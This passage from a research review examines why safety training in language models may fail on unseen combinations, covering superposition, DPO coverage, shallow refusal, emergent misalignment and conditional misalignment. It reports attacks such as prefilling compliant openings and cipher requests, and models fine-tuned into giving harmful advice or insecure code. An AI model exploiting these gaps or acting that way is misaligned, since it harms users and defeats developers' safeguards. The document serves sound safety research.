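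Effective interference is a measurement, but ordinary training can reduce it without any explicit orthogonality penalty. Costa and Tolooshams prove this for a restricted autoencoder in which the encoder and decoder use the same directions, all directions have length 1 and the encoder has no bias term. If features i and j are the only ones active on an example, with strengths z_i and z_j, one small gradient step on the reconstruction error changes their overlap to approximately

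ρ_ij − 2η ρ_ij ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖²

where η is the learning rate and d_i and d_j are the directions. Unless the two weighted directions coincide, an overlap of either sign moves towards zero. With an overlap of 0.6, strengths of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the squared length is 0.8 and the overlap falls to about 0.590. If the strengths stay at 1, about 80 such examples bring it down to 0.06. A pair that is active together on one example in 10,000 needs about 800,000 examples to get there, and a pair that is never active together gets no direct push.

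#### Co-activation is not always enough

When more features are active together, even seeing every pair may not make the directions orthogonal. In the same restricted autoencoder, let D_S contain the directions of the active features and z_S their strengths. Costa and Tolooshams show that if the code is the best possible for each example, then

(D_SᵀD_S − I) z_S = 0

The matrix in brackets holds the overlaps between active features, with zeros on its diagonal. The equation requires each feature's total interference to cancel for the code vector that occurred, which is weaker than requiring every overlap to be zero. If the observed codes span the space of active features, all the overlaps must be zero, but otherwise some can be nonzero.

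Suppose four features always fire together, each at strength 1. Features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.4, as do 3 and 4. Features 1 and 3 overlap by −0.4, as do 2 and 4. The other two pairs are orthogonal. Every feature then receives interference of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

A count of co-active pairs would show that all six pairs appear in the data. But if only features 1 and 2 later fire, each is read out as 1.4, and if only features 1 and 3 fire, each is read out as 0.6. The data has no examples of two features firing without the other two. With only two features, a single example of both firing is enough to rule out any overlap, so this problem appears only in larger groups.

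#### The experiment on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activity from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with about 40 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap between feature directions rose, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. In the restricted version, feature pairs that were often or strongly active together ended up with almost no overlap.

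Most pairs of features are rarely active together. If 40 features are active at a time and all 16,384 are used equally often, a given pair is active together on 40 × 39/(16,384 × 16,383) of tokens, or about one in 172,000. In practice, related features are active together far more often than that, so many other pairs must be active together less often.

Adding a bias, letting the encoder's strength vary or giving the encoder its own directions weakened the tendency towards orthogonality. Features that were active together could then keep a positive overlap because the encoder compensated for it. In autoencoders with separate encoder directions, the interactions between features, measured in absolute value, amounted to roughly 40–50% of the size of the reconstruction.

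The theory assumes a fixed set of active features and treats the encoder's codes as close to optimal. Costa and Tolooshams note that this approximation can get worse when the data change, which is when unfamiliar combinations are most likely. The experiment used dictionaries fitted to a language model's activity. It is good evidence that training on co-active features leaves other overlaps in place, but it does not measure how those overlaps affect the model's answers.

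### Combinations that natural data never produce

Stevinson and colleagues studied a case in which unusual combinations do change a network's answers. They trained small classifiers that had to pass information about many classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, then tested them on inputs with small changes designed to cause wrong answers. Such inputs can activate features in combinations that natural data never contain. If interference between overlapping features causes the wrong answers, the changes that succeed should follow the pattern of overlaps.

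The changes that fooled the classifiers closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. For random changes, the similarity was about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempts to fool the classifiers succeeded.

A further experiment varied which features were active together in the training data. When features came in pairs, the two members of each pair became orthogonal, but the angles between different pairs remained free and varied with the random starting weights. An altered input that fooled one network also fooled another 33% of the time. This rate was 5% when features were uncorrelated, which left all the angles free, and 98% when correlations across the whole data fixed the entire arrangement. The training data can therefore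 fix some angles while others depend on the starting weights, and two networks that perform equally well on familiar inputs can fail on different unfamiliar ones.

The pattern also appeared in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. They altered pictures to push the networks toward a chosen wrong class, then measured how the scores changed for classes other than the true and chosen ones. The correlation between these changes and the overlaps between class directions was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional networks were also less accurate on unaltered pictures (58.7% against 89.3%), so the strongest effect comes from extreme compression.

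Weight decay produced a similar effect without a narrow layer. Raising its strength from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Decay removed a harmful interaction in the worked example, but here it packed the features into fewer dimensions and increased their interference.

These results show that superposition is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is the only cause. They also chose their altered inputs to find the most damaging overlaps, whereas a new combination that comes up in ordinary use, such as a Turkish request to a model with tools, might involve features that barely overlap.

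### Penalising every pair

The obvious alternative is to penalise the overlap between every pair of directions, whether or not the data ever activate both. For a fixed dictionary, this penalty depends only on the weights, so like weight decay it needs no examples. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features under the loss

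reconstruction error + λ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²

and inserted it halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through its dictionary. Then they fine-tuned the rest of the model around it on mathematical problems.

The full sum would have taken a lot of computation, so they penalised a random 1,024 directions at each step, or about one pair in 4,100. Unlike a gate that depends on activity, this sampling gives every pair the same chance of selection, including pairs that never occur together in any text.

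The total overlap fell as λ increased, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly. Miller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one feature without disturbing others. In 3,960 cases, they switched off the feature for a first name in a problem and switched on the feature for a different name. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. This is the study's closest test of an unfamiliar combination, because the researchers put a feature into a context that had not produced it.

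Other measurements were less clear. For example, the share of the original answer's wording that survived the swap in the same order was 0.763 with no penalty. It rose to 0.773 with the strongest penalty but fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. The study covers mainly mathematical reasoning, with the autoencoder in one layer, and swapping a name does not change the arithmetic. It shows that a model can tolerate the penalty on such a task, but not that unusual combinations of features become safe.

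The penalty can't remove all overlap either. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, under which the average squared overlap among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions is at least 1/m, counting each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. For the three directions in a plane, the nine squared overlaps must average at least 1/2. Three of the nine are 1, so the other six must average at least 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 overlaps in the table. A larger λ makes training resist overlap more strongly, but it can't lower the average below this bound.

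Training for robustness can reduce the crowding by making a network represent fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks to store 30 strong and 70 weak features in 20 dimensions. When the training data included inputs altered to cause errors, the network dropped all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Overlap fell, but the network lost information it would otherwise have kept.

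#### Why penalising expert weights did not work

Applying the idea to experts is harder because an expert is a function, so the overlap between two experts' outputs depends on the input. Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, tried to avoid this dependence by penalising the experts' weights. The method flattens each expert's weight matrix into a vector and penalises the squared overlap between every pair of vectors, even if no token activates either expert.

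Kim trained a model of about 130 million parameters with eight experts per layer and two active at a time. The penalty was meant to reduce the average squared overlap of the weights but increased it, by 114% at a strength of 0.01 and to about five times its original value at 0.2, the strongest setting. The original value was only 0.0005, so the weights were nearly orthogonal even at the strongest setting. Kim suggests that the penalty interfered with training, but the cause of the increase remains unclear.

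The penalty barely changed the overlap between the outputs of active experts, which was 0.572 without it and between 0.564 and 0.593 with it. These values are about a thousand times the overlap of the unpenalised weights. Across seven penalty strengths, Kim found no significant correlation between weight overlap and output overlap. With the penalty, prediction improved by 0.9% on one set of texts and worsened by 0.9% on another.

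Experts with orthogonal weights can still give overlapping outputs. Suppose expert 1 leaves a two-number input unchanged and expert 2 reverses the sign of the second number. Their weight matrices, written row by row, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), and the inner product of these lists is 0. On the input (1, 0), both experts output (1, 0), so their overlap is 1. On (0, 1), their outputs are opposite, so their overlap is −1. Orthogonality guarantees only that these two overlaps add up to zero. If most real inputs resemble (1, 0), the experts will usually give nearly the same output.

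Kim proposes penalising the outputs directly, as Guo and colleagues do. If the penalty covers only the experts that the router selects, it again leaves pairs that are never selected together unconstrained. A developer could instead run all eight experts on every training token and penalise all 28 pairs, which would take four times as much expert computation as running two. The penalty would then no longer depend on which experts are active together, but it would still depend on the training tokens. Two experts whose outputs are orthogonal on English chat can overlap on Turkish text that the penalty never covered.

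### The case for leaving some overlap

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between feature directions can be useful when the features are correlated, although all-pairs penalties treat it as a defect. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia text, excluding common function words, and trained an autoencoder to record which of them appeared in each passage, using far fewer dimensions than words. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so the network gave them overlapping directions. When both are present, interference from "December" increases the output for "Christmas" and makes the reconstruction more accurate.

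The network also reconstructed "Beatles" better with the surrounding words than from that word alone in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and a threshold kept the network from wrongly outputting it. A penalty that made all these words' directions orthogonal would remove the overlap that helps reconstruction as well as the overlap that harms it.

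Sharing directions also reduces the sum of squared weights. Suppose a network stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. If it gives each feature a direction of length about 1 and filters out the interference, its squared weights add up to about 10,000. If the features are so strongly correlated that 1,000 dimensions capture nearly all their variation, a solution that uses the correlations needs a total of only about 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours sharing, and Prieto and colleagues found more sharing when they used weight decay or a very narrow layer.

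Training can make co-active features orthogonal or leave them overlapping. Frequent co-activation creates pressure during training to control the interference between two features, which may happen by separating them or by making the interference helpful. The outcome depends partly on how much room the network has. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the directions for the months of the year went from an ordered circle with substantial overlaps to being nearly orthogonal. The design of the encoder also matters, as Costa and Tolooshams showed with less restricted autoencoders.

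Prieto and colleagues note that helpful interference becomes less well aligned with the true signal when test data have different correlations from the training data. In the "Beatles" example, the network explained more than half of the variation in the word's presence across ordinary passages, but almost none when the word appeared with no others. A feature that tracks harmful requests could likewise depend on the English chats in which it usually occurs, and could register too weakly when the same request arrives in an unfamiliar setting.

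A developer could accept overlap between months and song titles while protecting the few features that a safety constraint depends on. Stevinson and colleagues tried something close to this in small classifiers by keeping one class direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Changes that exploited overlaps between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs. Keeping a feature's direction exactly orthogonal to all the rest uses a whole dimension, so a layer with thousands of dimensions has room to protect ten features this way but not all of them. The developer would also have to identify the right features in advance, and each would have to track the same thing in contexts that the data did not contain.

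## Which parts of safety training bind only in the contexts they were applied to?

Developers mostly train a language model for safety by working on its responses, not its internal features. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the data can lack combinations in either the prompts or the responses. A developer could collect harmful requests in every language and still have no example of a response that starts to comply and then stops.

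The developer chooses the prompts in all the methods below, so no method acts directly on a prompt outside the chosen set. The methods differ in where the responses come from.

| Constraint | Source of the responses | Little or no direct effect on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | Refusals written in advance | Answers that have already begun to comply |
| Reward, cost or KL penalty on sampled responses | The model in training | Responses that the model almost never produces in training |
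| Direct preference optimization | A fixed set of response pairs | Responses outside the pairs |
| Penalty from an internal detector | The fine-tuning text | Text that the detector confidently misses |

### Refusal fine-tuning

In refusal fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write the loss as

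L = −E_{(x,r)∼D} [ Σ_t log p_θ(r_{t+1} | x, r_{≤t}) ]

Here x is a harmful prompt from the dataset D, r is its refusal, and r_{≤t} is the first t tokens of that refusal. Each training step raises the probability of the next refusal token, given the prompt and the refusal so far.

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B this way. Their larger dataset had 5,000 harmful instructions and 30,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. The model resisted plainly worded harmful requests but did poorly on disguised ones, such as requests in the past tense or in a cipher. When the researchers sampled 128 responses to each disguised request and kept the best, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 60%. The model could therefore respond safely to many of these requests, but not reliably.

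Short, uniform refusals may be so easy to learn that the model relies on surface features of the training prompts. The model's internal activity on disguised harmful requests overlapped with its activity on harmless instructions. If the gradients overlap too, the helpful examples in the dataset could push the model towards answering the disguised requests.

### Rewards and costs averaged over prompts

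Reinforcement learning replaces the written refusal with a score. The model writes a response y to each prompt, and training maximises

E_{x∼ρ} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

where ρ is the distribution of training prompts, π is the model and r is the reward. A developer can also measure harm separately with a cost c and require that

E_{x∼ρ} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. A limit on the average leaves room for a high violation rate in a rare combination.

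Both averages are over the training prompts, but users care about the prompts they will send. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses separate notation for the contexts in which the training reward is computed and those in which performance is measured.

The reward usually comes from a second model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. This reward model can score a response wrongly because nobody rated anything similar, even if the prompt is in the training set.

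With a KL penalty of strength β added to the reward, the best response distribution for a prompt is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Suppose the reference model refuses a request half the time, the reward is 1 higher for refusing than for answering, and β is 0.5. The odds of refusing then rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so the model refuses 88% of the time.

### KL penalties on sampled and fixed responses

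The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the current model's own responses, so if the model starts giving a new kind of response, the samples include it and the penalty rises.

Sampling takes a lot of computation, so many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Each pair has a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and the loss is

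L_DPO = −E_{(x,y⁺,y⁻)∼D} log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Researchers derived this loss from the KL-penalised reward objective, so the two can look equivalent. But the DPO loss compares the model with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair.

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful prompt by refusing, giving a partial answer, or giving a full answer. The dataset contains a pair in which refusing is preferred to the partial answer, but no pair includes the full answer.

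| Response | In the pair? | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | preferred | 0.495 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Partial answer | rejected | 0.495 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Full answer | no | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Both models make a refusal twice as likely as a partial answer, so their DPO losses are equal. Their KL divergence from the reference model is 0.06 for model A and 3.89 for model B. A penalty on sampled responses would reveal this difference almost immediately, because 91% of model B's samples are full answers.

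#### The coverage result

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. They say that the reference model covers another model π with constant C if, for every prompt that can occur in training and every response,

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

For model B, the largest ratio is 0.91/0.01 = 91. Global coverage requires a single C that works for every possible model, so the reference model must give every response some minimum probability. Local coverage requires C to work only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

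Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a model can fit the preferences well on the reference model's responses and still have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, because it gives some probability to a response that the reference model never produces. With global coverage, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the coverage constant and ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses.

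For reinforcement learning with sampled responses, local coverage is enough. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the trained model's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, so the theorem requires coverage only for models within that bound.

The guarantee can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20, well above model B's 3.89. Song and colleagues point out that a model with bounded KL divergence can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference model does.

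The theorem concerns missing responses, and both coverage conditions apply only to prompts that can occur in training. If all the training prompts are in English, sampling from the current model can reveal unexpected responses to English prompts but produces no responses to Turkish ones.

#### Adding sampled responses to DPO

Song and colleagues tested a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples, which need no ratings. On a summarisation task with the Pythia models, the hybrid reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 at 1.4 billion parameters and from 69.0 to 49.0 at 2.8 billion. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger. It still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and the experiments tested summarisation and general chat rather than safety.

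Two simulations tested how training on preference pairs affects responses outside those pairs. In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the pairs covered only 50 of those responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the second, 500 responses had no features in common, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality. The effect on unseen responses was helpful when shared features predicted the reward, but without shared features DPO had no information about which unseen responses were good.

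Later work changes either the penalty or the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. The chi-squared term grows with the ratio π/π_ref rather than its logarithm, so it increases far more than the KL term when a response becomes much more likely. With that paper's scaling, the chi-squared term is 0.06 for model A and about 41 for model B.

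*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in rounds, where the updated model writes the responses for the next batch of preferences. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model covers the best model's responses better than the original did, so the next batch is more informative. With a fixed dataset, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Generating new responses in each round still doesn't supply missing prompts.

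### Selective generalization

A developer can also compute a KL penalty on prompts unrelated to the task, to stop training on one subject from changing behaviour on others. One such change is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from a narrow subject makes a model misbehave on many others.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways to prevent such changes with a small amount of alignment data, meaning examples of the behaviour they wanted to preserve. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. Their alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The KL method minimises

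E_{(x,y)∼T} [ −log π_θ(y|x) ] + λ E_{x∼A} [ KL divergence between π_θ and π_0 on x ]

where T is the medical data, A is the alignment data and π_0 is the model before fine-tuning.

Mixing the alignment data into the training set did not help and slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving those examples more weight did help, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. No method removed the trade-off between alignment and learning the medical behaviour, but the KL penalty and a version of DPO balanced the two best. They beat methods that constrained the model's internal representations or restricted its weight updates to a direction associated with safety.

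The KL penalty's advantage over mixing is puzzling. If the original model writes the answers in the alignment data, the average of −log π_θ(y|x) equals KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) plus a constant, so ordinary training on those answers is itself a KL penalty. A reader of the post made a similar point. Part of the gap may therefore come from who wrote the answers. The gap may also arise because a KL penalty can use the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas mixing uses only the token that appears in the answer, and a model can memorise 300 answers without keeping the rest of its behaviour.

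#### Agreement learned from missing disagreement

In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always correct, so the training data themselves lacked any example of a user asking to confirm a wrong answer. Agreeing with every user therefore fitted the data as well as agreeing only with users who were right.

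After training, the model was better at mathematics but also confirmed more wrong answers, including on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The increase was larger in mathematics than for questions about capital cities or medicine. The alignment data showed the assistant correcting users about capital cities. Removing the part of each task gradient that pointed along the alignment gradient worked best here, though the KL penalty also looked promising. The results varied a lot across six training runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

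#### Outside the penalty's prompts

In the medical experiment, the KL penalty also affected new prompts, since the general test questions were separate from the 300 alignment examples. But this effect depended on the subject of the alignment data. In the experiment on agreement, examples about greatest common divisors prevented the problem on that topic, but examples about more distant subjects did not.

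Protection can be limited to the specific examples used in training, as a smaller test shows. Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to choose a colour from a position and a trigger word from one of seven categories. When they then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples for one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but not on the rest of its category. With five words, accuracy also rose in some categories that had no added examples, but it recovered slowly on words for negative emotions.

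This test mixed in examples and did not use a KL penalty, so it can't show how far a KL penalty's effect spreads. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) gives some evidence from reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty only partly prevented the model from forgetting earlier abilities, and averaging the model's weights from before and after training worked much better.

### Narrow and general solutions

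If all the harmful examples are medical, "give bad advice" and "give bad advice only about medicine" both fit the data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) examines why a fine-tuned model tends to learn the general rule.

They trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. To obtain the narrow rule, they used a loss of the same form as the KL method above, with the penalty applied to parallel questions in other subjects, such as finance. They computed the penalty along both good and bad answers, so it also covered cases where a bad answer to a non-medical question had already begun.

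| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

With less dilution, models trained on a mix of good and bad advice still became generally misaligned, even though only a sixth of the data was bad. The KL penalty separated the two behaviours, which mixing in good advice could not do.

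A weaker KL penalty could give a misleading result. Some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. The general tendency was still present but too weak to show up in their answers to the test questions.

#### Why the general rule was easier to learn

The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, needed a smaller change to the weights, and was more robust to random changes in them. When the researchers continued training a narrow model without the KL penalty, it returned to general misalignment. Training on the medical data alone therefore favoured the general solution, even though both solutions produce the same behaviour on medical questions.

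One of the researchers suggested an explanation in the discussion of the post. A narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical, and the usual loss penalises even rare mistakes heavily. Suppose a general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. A narrow model gives the answer a probability of 0.85 on the 95% of questions that it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the other 5%. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.808, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.38.

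A reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Someone replied that some questions are unclear, such as one about jaw pain that might be dental, and that even slight uncertainty would put the narrow model at some disadvantage. Another reader noted that GPT-4o had written the data under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. A model might reproduce that instruction more easily than a conditional rule. These explanations are compatible, but the experiments don't test them separately.

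Later results are mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that kept better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to small properties of the data. Models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers equalised response lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalisation as unresolved. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, which makes exact percentages hard to compare across studies.

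If safe behaviour followed the same pattern, a model would learn "refuse harmful requests" more easily than "refuse harmful requests in English", and an English dataset might be enough. The medical experiments don't show that it does, because they concern a harmful behaviour that the model may already represent as one broad concept.

### Penalties from an internal detector

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Developers can use its output as a penalty, which could help with behaviour that is hard to recognise from text, such as deception. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested the method on toxic language. Their loss is

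L = L_LM + λ · p(h), with p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, h is the activity in one layer, and w and b are the probe's fixed weights. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic.

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the chain rule gives

∂p/∂h = p(1 − p) · w

The direction of the correction is always w, and its size is proportional to p(1 − p).

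| Probe's estimate p | p(1 − p) | Size relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.04 |

If the probe assigns a toxic text a 0.001 probability of being toxic, the correction is 250 times smaller than at 0.5, so the penalty has little effect on the text even though it is in the training data. The correction is also small at 0.99, although the probe classifies the text correctly.

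A developer could strengthen the correction at high p by using −log(1 − p) as the penalty, whose gradient is p · w. The correction would then be nearly at full strength at p = 0.99 but still tiny at p = 0.001. Penalising w · h + b directly would apply the same correction to every text, including harmless text.

The probe's ability to recognise toxic text depends on its own training data. Wehner and Fritz trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses to toxic online comments, with labels from a text classifier. The probe could give a low estimate for a kind of toxicity missing from those responses, even if that kind is common in the fine-tuning data.

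They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, on 10,000 toxic comments. The share of toxic responses rose from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it. They measured these rates on 100 prompts after a single training run, so the difference is three responses and could easily be due to chance. When they averaged the estimates of ten probes, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 did not steadily reduce toxicity. Weak gradients might explain this, but the study doesn't isolate their effect. They also computed p from activity averaged over a whole batch, so one toxic text among milder ones might barely change the estimate.

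Wehner and Fritz had more success when they used the probe to rank responses. The model generated five responses to each prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity estimate over the one with the highest. Toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.14, compared with 0.11 when a text classifier ranked the responses. The gradient no longer passes through the probe, so the factor p(1 − p) disappears. But if the probe misses a toxic response, DPO may still train the model to prefer it.

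### Position within a response

The text a model has already written is part of the context for its next token, so refusal training may act at the beginning of a response and have little effect later. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) found that safety training can change a model's output mainly over the first few tokens. If someone supplies the opening of a compliant answer, the model may continue it instead of refusing.

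The refusal loss partly explains why some safety training binds only in the contexts it was applied to. It trains each late token of a refusal after a harmful prompt and the beginning of that refusal. The data contain no examples in which the model begins a harmful answer to a harmful prompt and then refuses, even if the prompt itself is common.

Lyu and colleagues add that the model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal. When the model assigns probability p to the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the gradient has size 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, even an untrained model can predict much of the rest, and at a probability of 0.95 the gradient has size only 0.05.

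In two Llama models tested on 256 harmful instructions, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, for both refusals and harmful answers. The proof assumes that later probabilities come close to 1, but the paper describes values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, half of the possible gradient remains, so predictability weakens the training signal from later tokens but doesn't remove it.

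#### When the first tokens settle the outcome

Reinforcement learning scores complete responses, but it can concentrate on early tokens for another reason. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses an objective that adds a KL penalty to the expected harm of a response. The gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

∇E[Harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t, ∇log P(y_t | y_{<t}) ) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the text before it, and h_t is the expected harm of the whole response once the model has chosen y_t. The covariance measures whether making a token more likely goes with more or less harm. If the earlier tokens already determine the harm, h_t is the same for every choice of y_t and the covariance is zero.

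If every response that starts with "Sorry" is harmless and every response that starts with "Sure" is harmful, all the gradient falls on the first token. Training doesn't teach the model to stop after it has said "Sure", because no continuation from there is safer than another.

In practice, a model may sometimes turn back after "Sure". If it does so with probability q, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of turning back is proportional to q(1 − q), the same form as for the probe. At q = 0.001, this factor is about 0.001. Successful training on the first token also makes "Sure" rarer in the samples, and if only one response in 100 still begins that way, the average signal is about 0.00001.

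Young argues that better optimization or more data cannot produce deep safety under this objective. The zero-gradient result is exact only when the early tokens determine whether the response is harmful. Training can still change the model's predictions for later tokens through shared weights, but under the same assumption those changes are unrelated to harm.

Some experiments found stronger effects late in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with training in stages. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also better resisted attempts to supply the opening of their response. DPO's rejected responses include the later parts of harmful answers, which a well-trained model would rarely produce in its own samples. A fixed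 dataset can therefore cover late positions that sampling from the current model misses, although sampling is better at covering new responses that the model drifts towards during training.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the difference between preferred and rejected responses in preference data is often concentrated in the early tokens.

A model can also carry information about harm that its training has not connected to refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of responses. A simple classifier could separate harmful responses from harmless ones using the model's activity at those tokens, and the separation grew clearer further into the response. The response's own last token gave a much weaker signal.

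How far into a response safety training holds can also depend on the prompt. Young analyses one prompt at a time and notes that a model may be safe deep into its responses on training prompts but only at the start on new ones. A developer who added examples of refusing partway through a harmful answer, but only in English chats, would still have no such examples in Turkish.

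## Does safe behaviour carry over to combinations that training left out?

Experiments on how far safe behaviour spreads beyond its training examples have had mixed results. In several studies, models that behaved well on ordinary chat questions misbehaved when a prompt resembled part of their training data, when they had tools, or when the harm was clear only from a picture. But in a large experiment at OpenAI, training good behaviour on health questions also reduced cheating on coding tasks.

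### Safe on ordinary questions, unsafe near the training data

Adding good examples to the training data is a common remedy for emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy and two others, and found that all three could leave conditional misalignment, which is misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data.

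For their simplest experiment, they generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. None of the eight test questions asked for a recipe, and each had an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. The table gives three of the pairs for GPT-4o trained on the 20% mix.

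| Ordinary question | Misaligned answers | Sea-related version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer who used only ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. The only sea-related questions in the training data were requests for recipes, but the bad behaviour carried over to other sea-related questions. The good recipes kept it out of conversations that weren't about the sea.

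The effect was larger with insecure code, meaning code with security flaws that the assistant supplies without warning. Dubiński and colleagues mixed this code with ordinary chat requests and helpful answers, then tested the models with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to write each answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under this prompt. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

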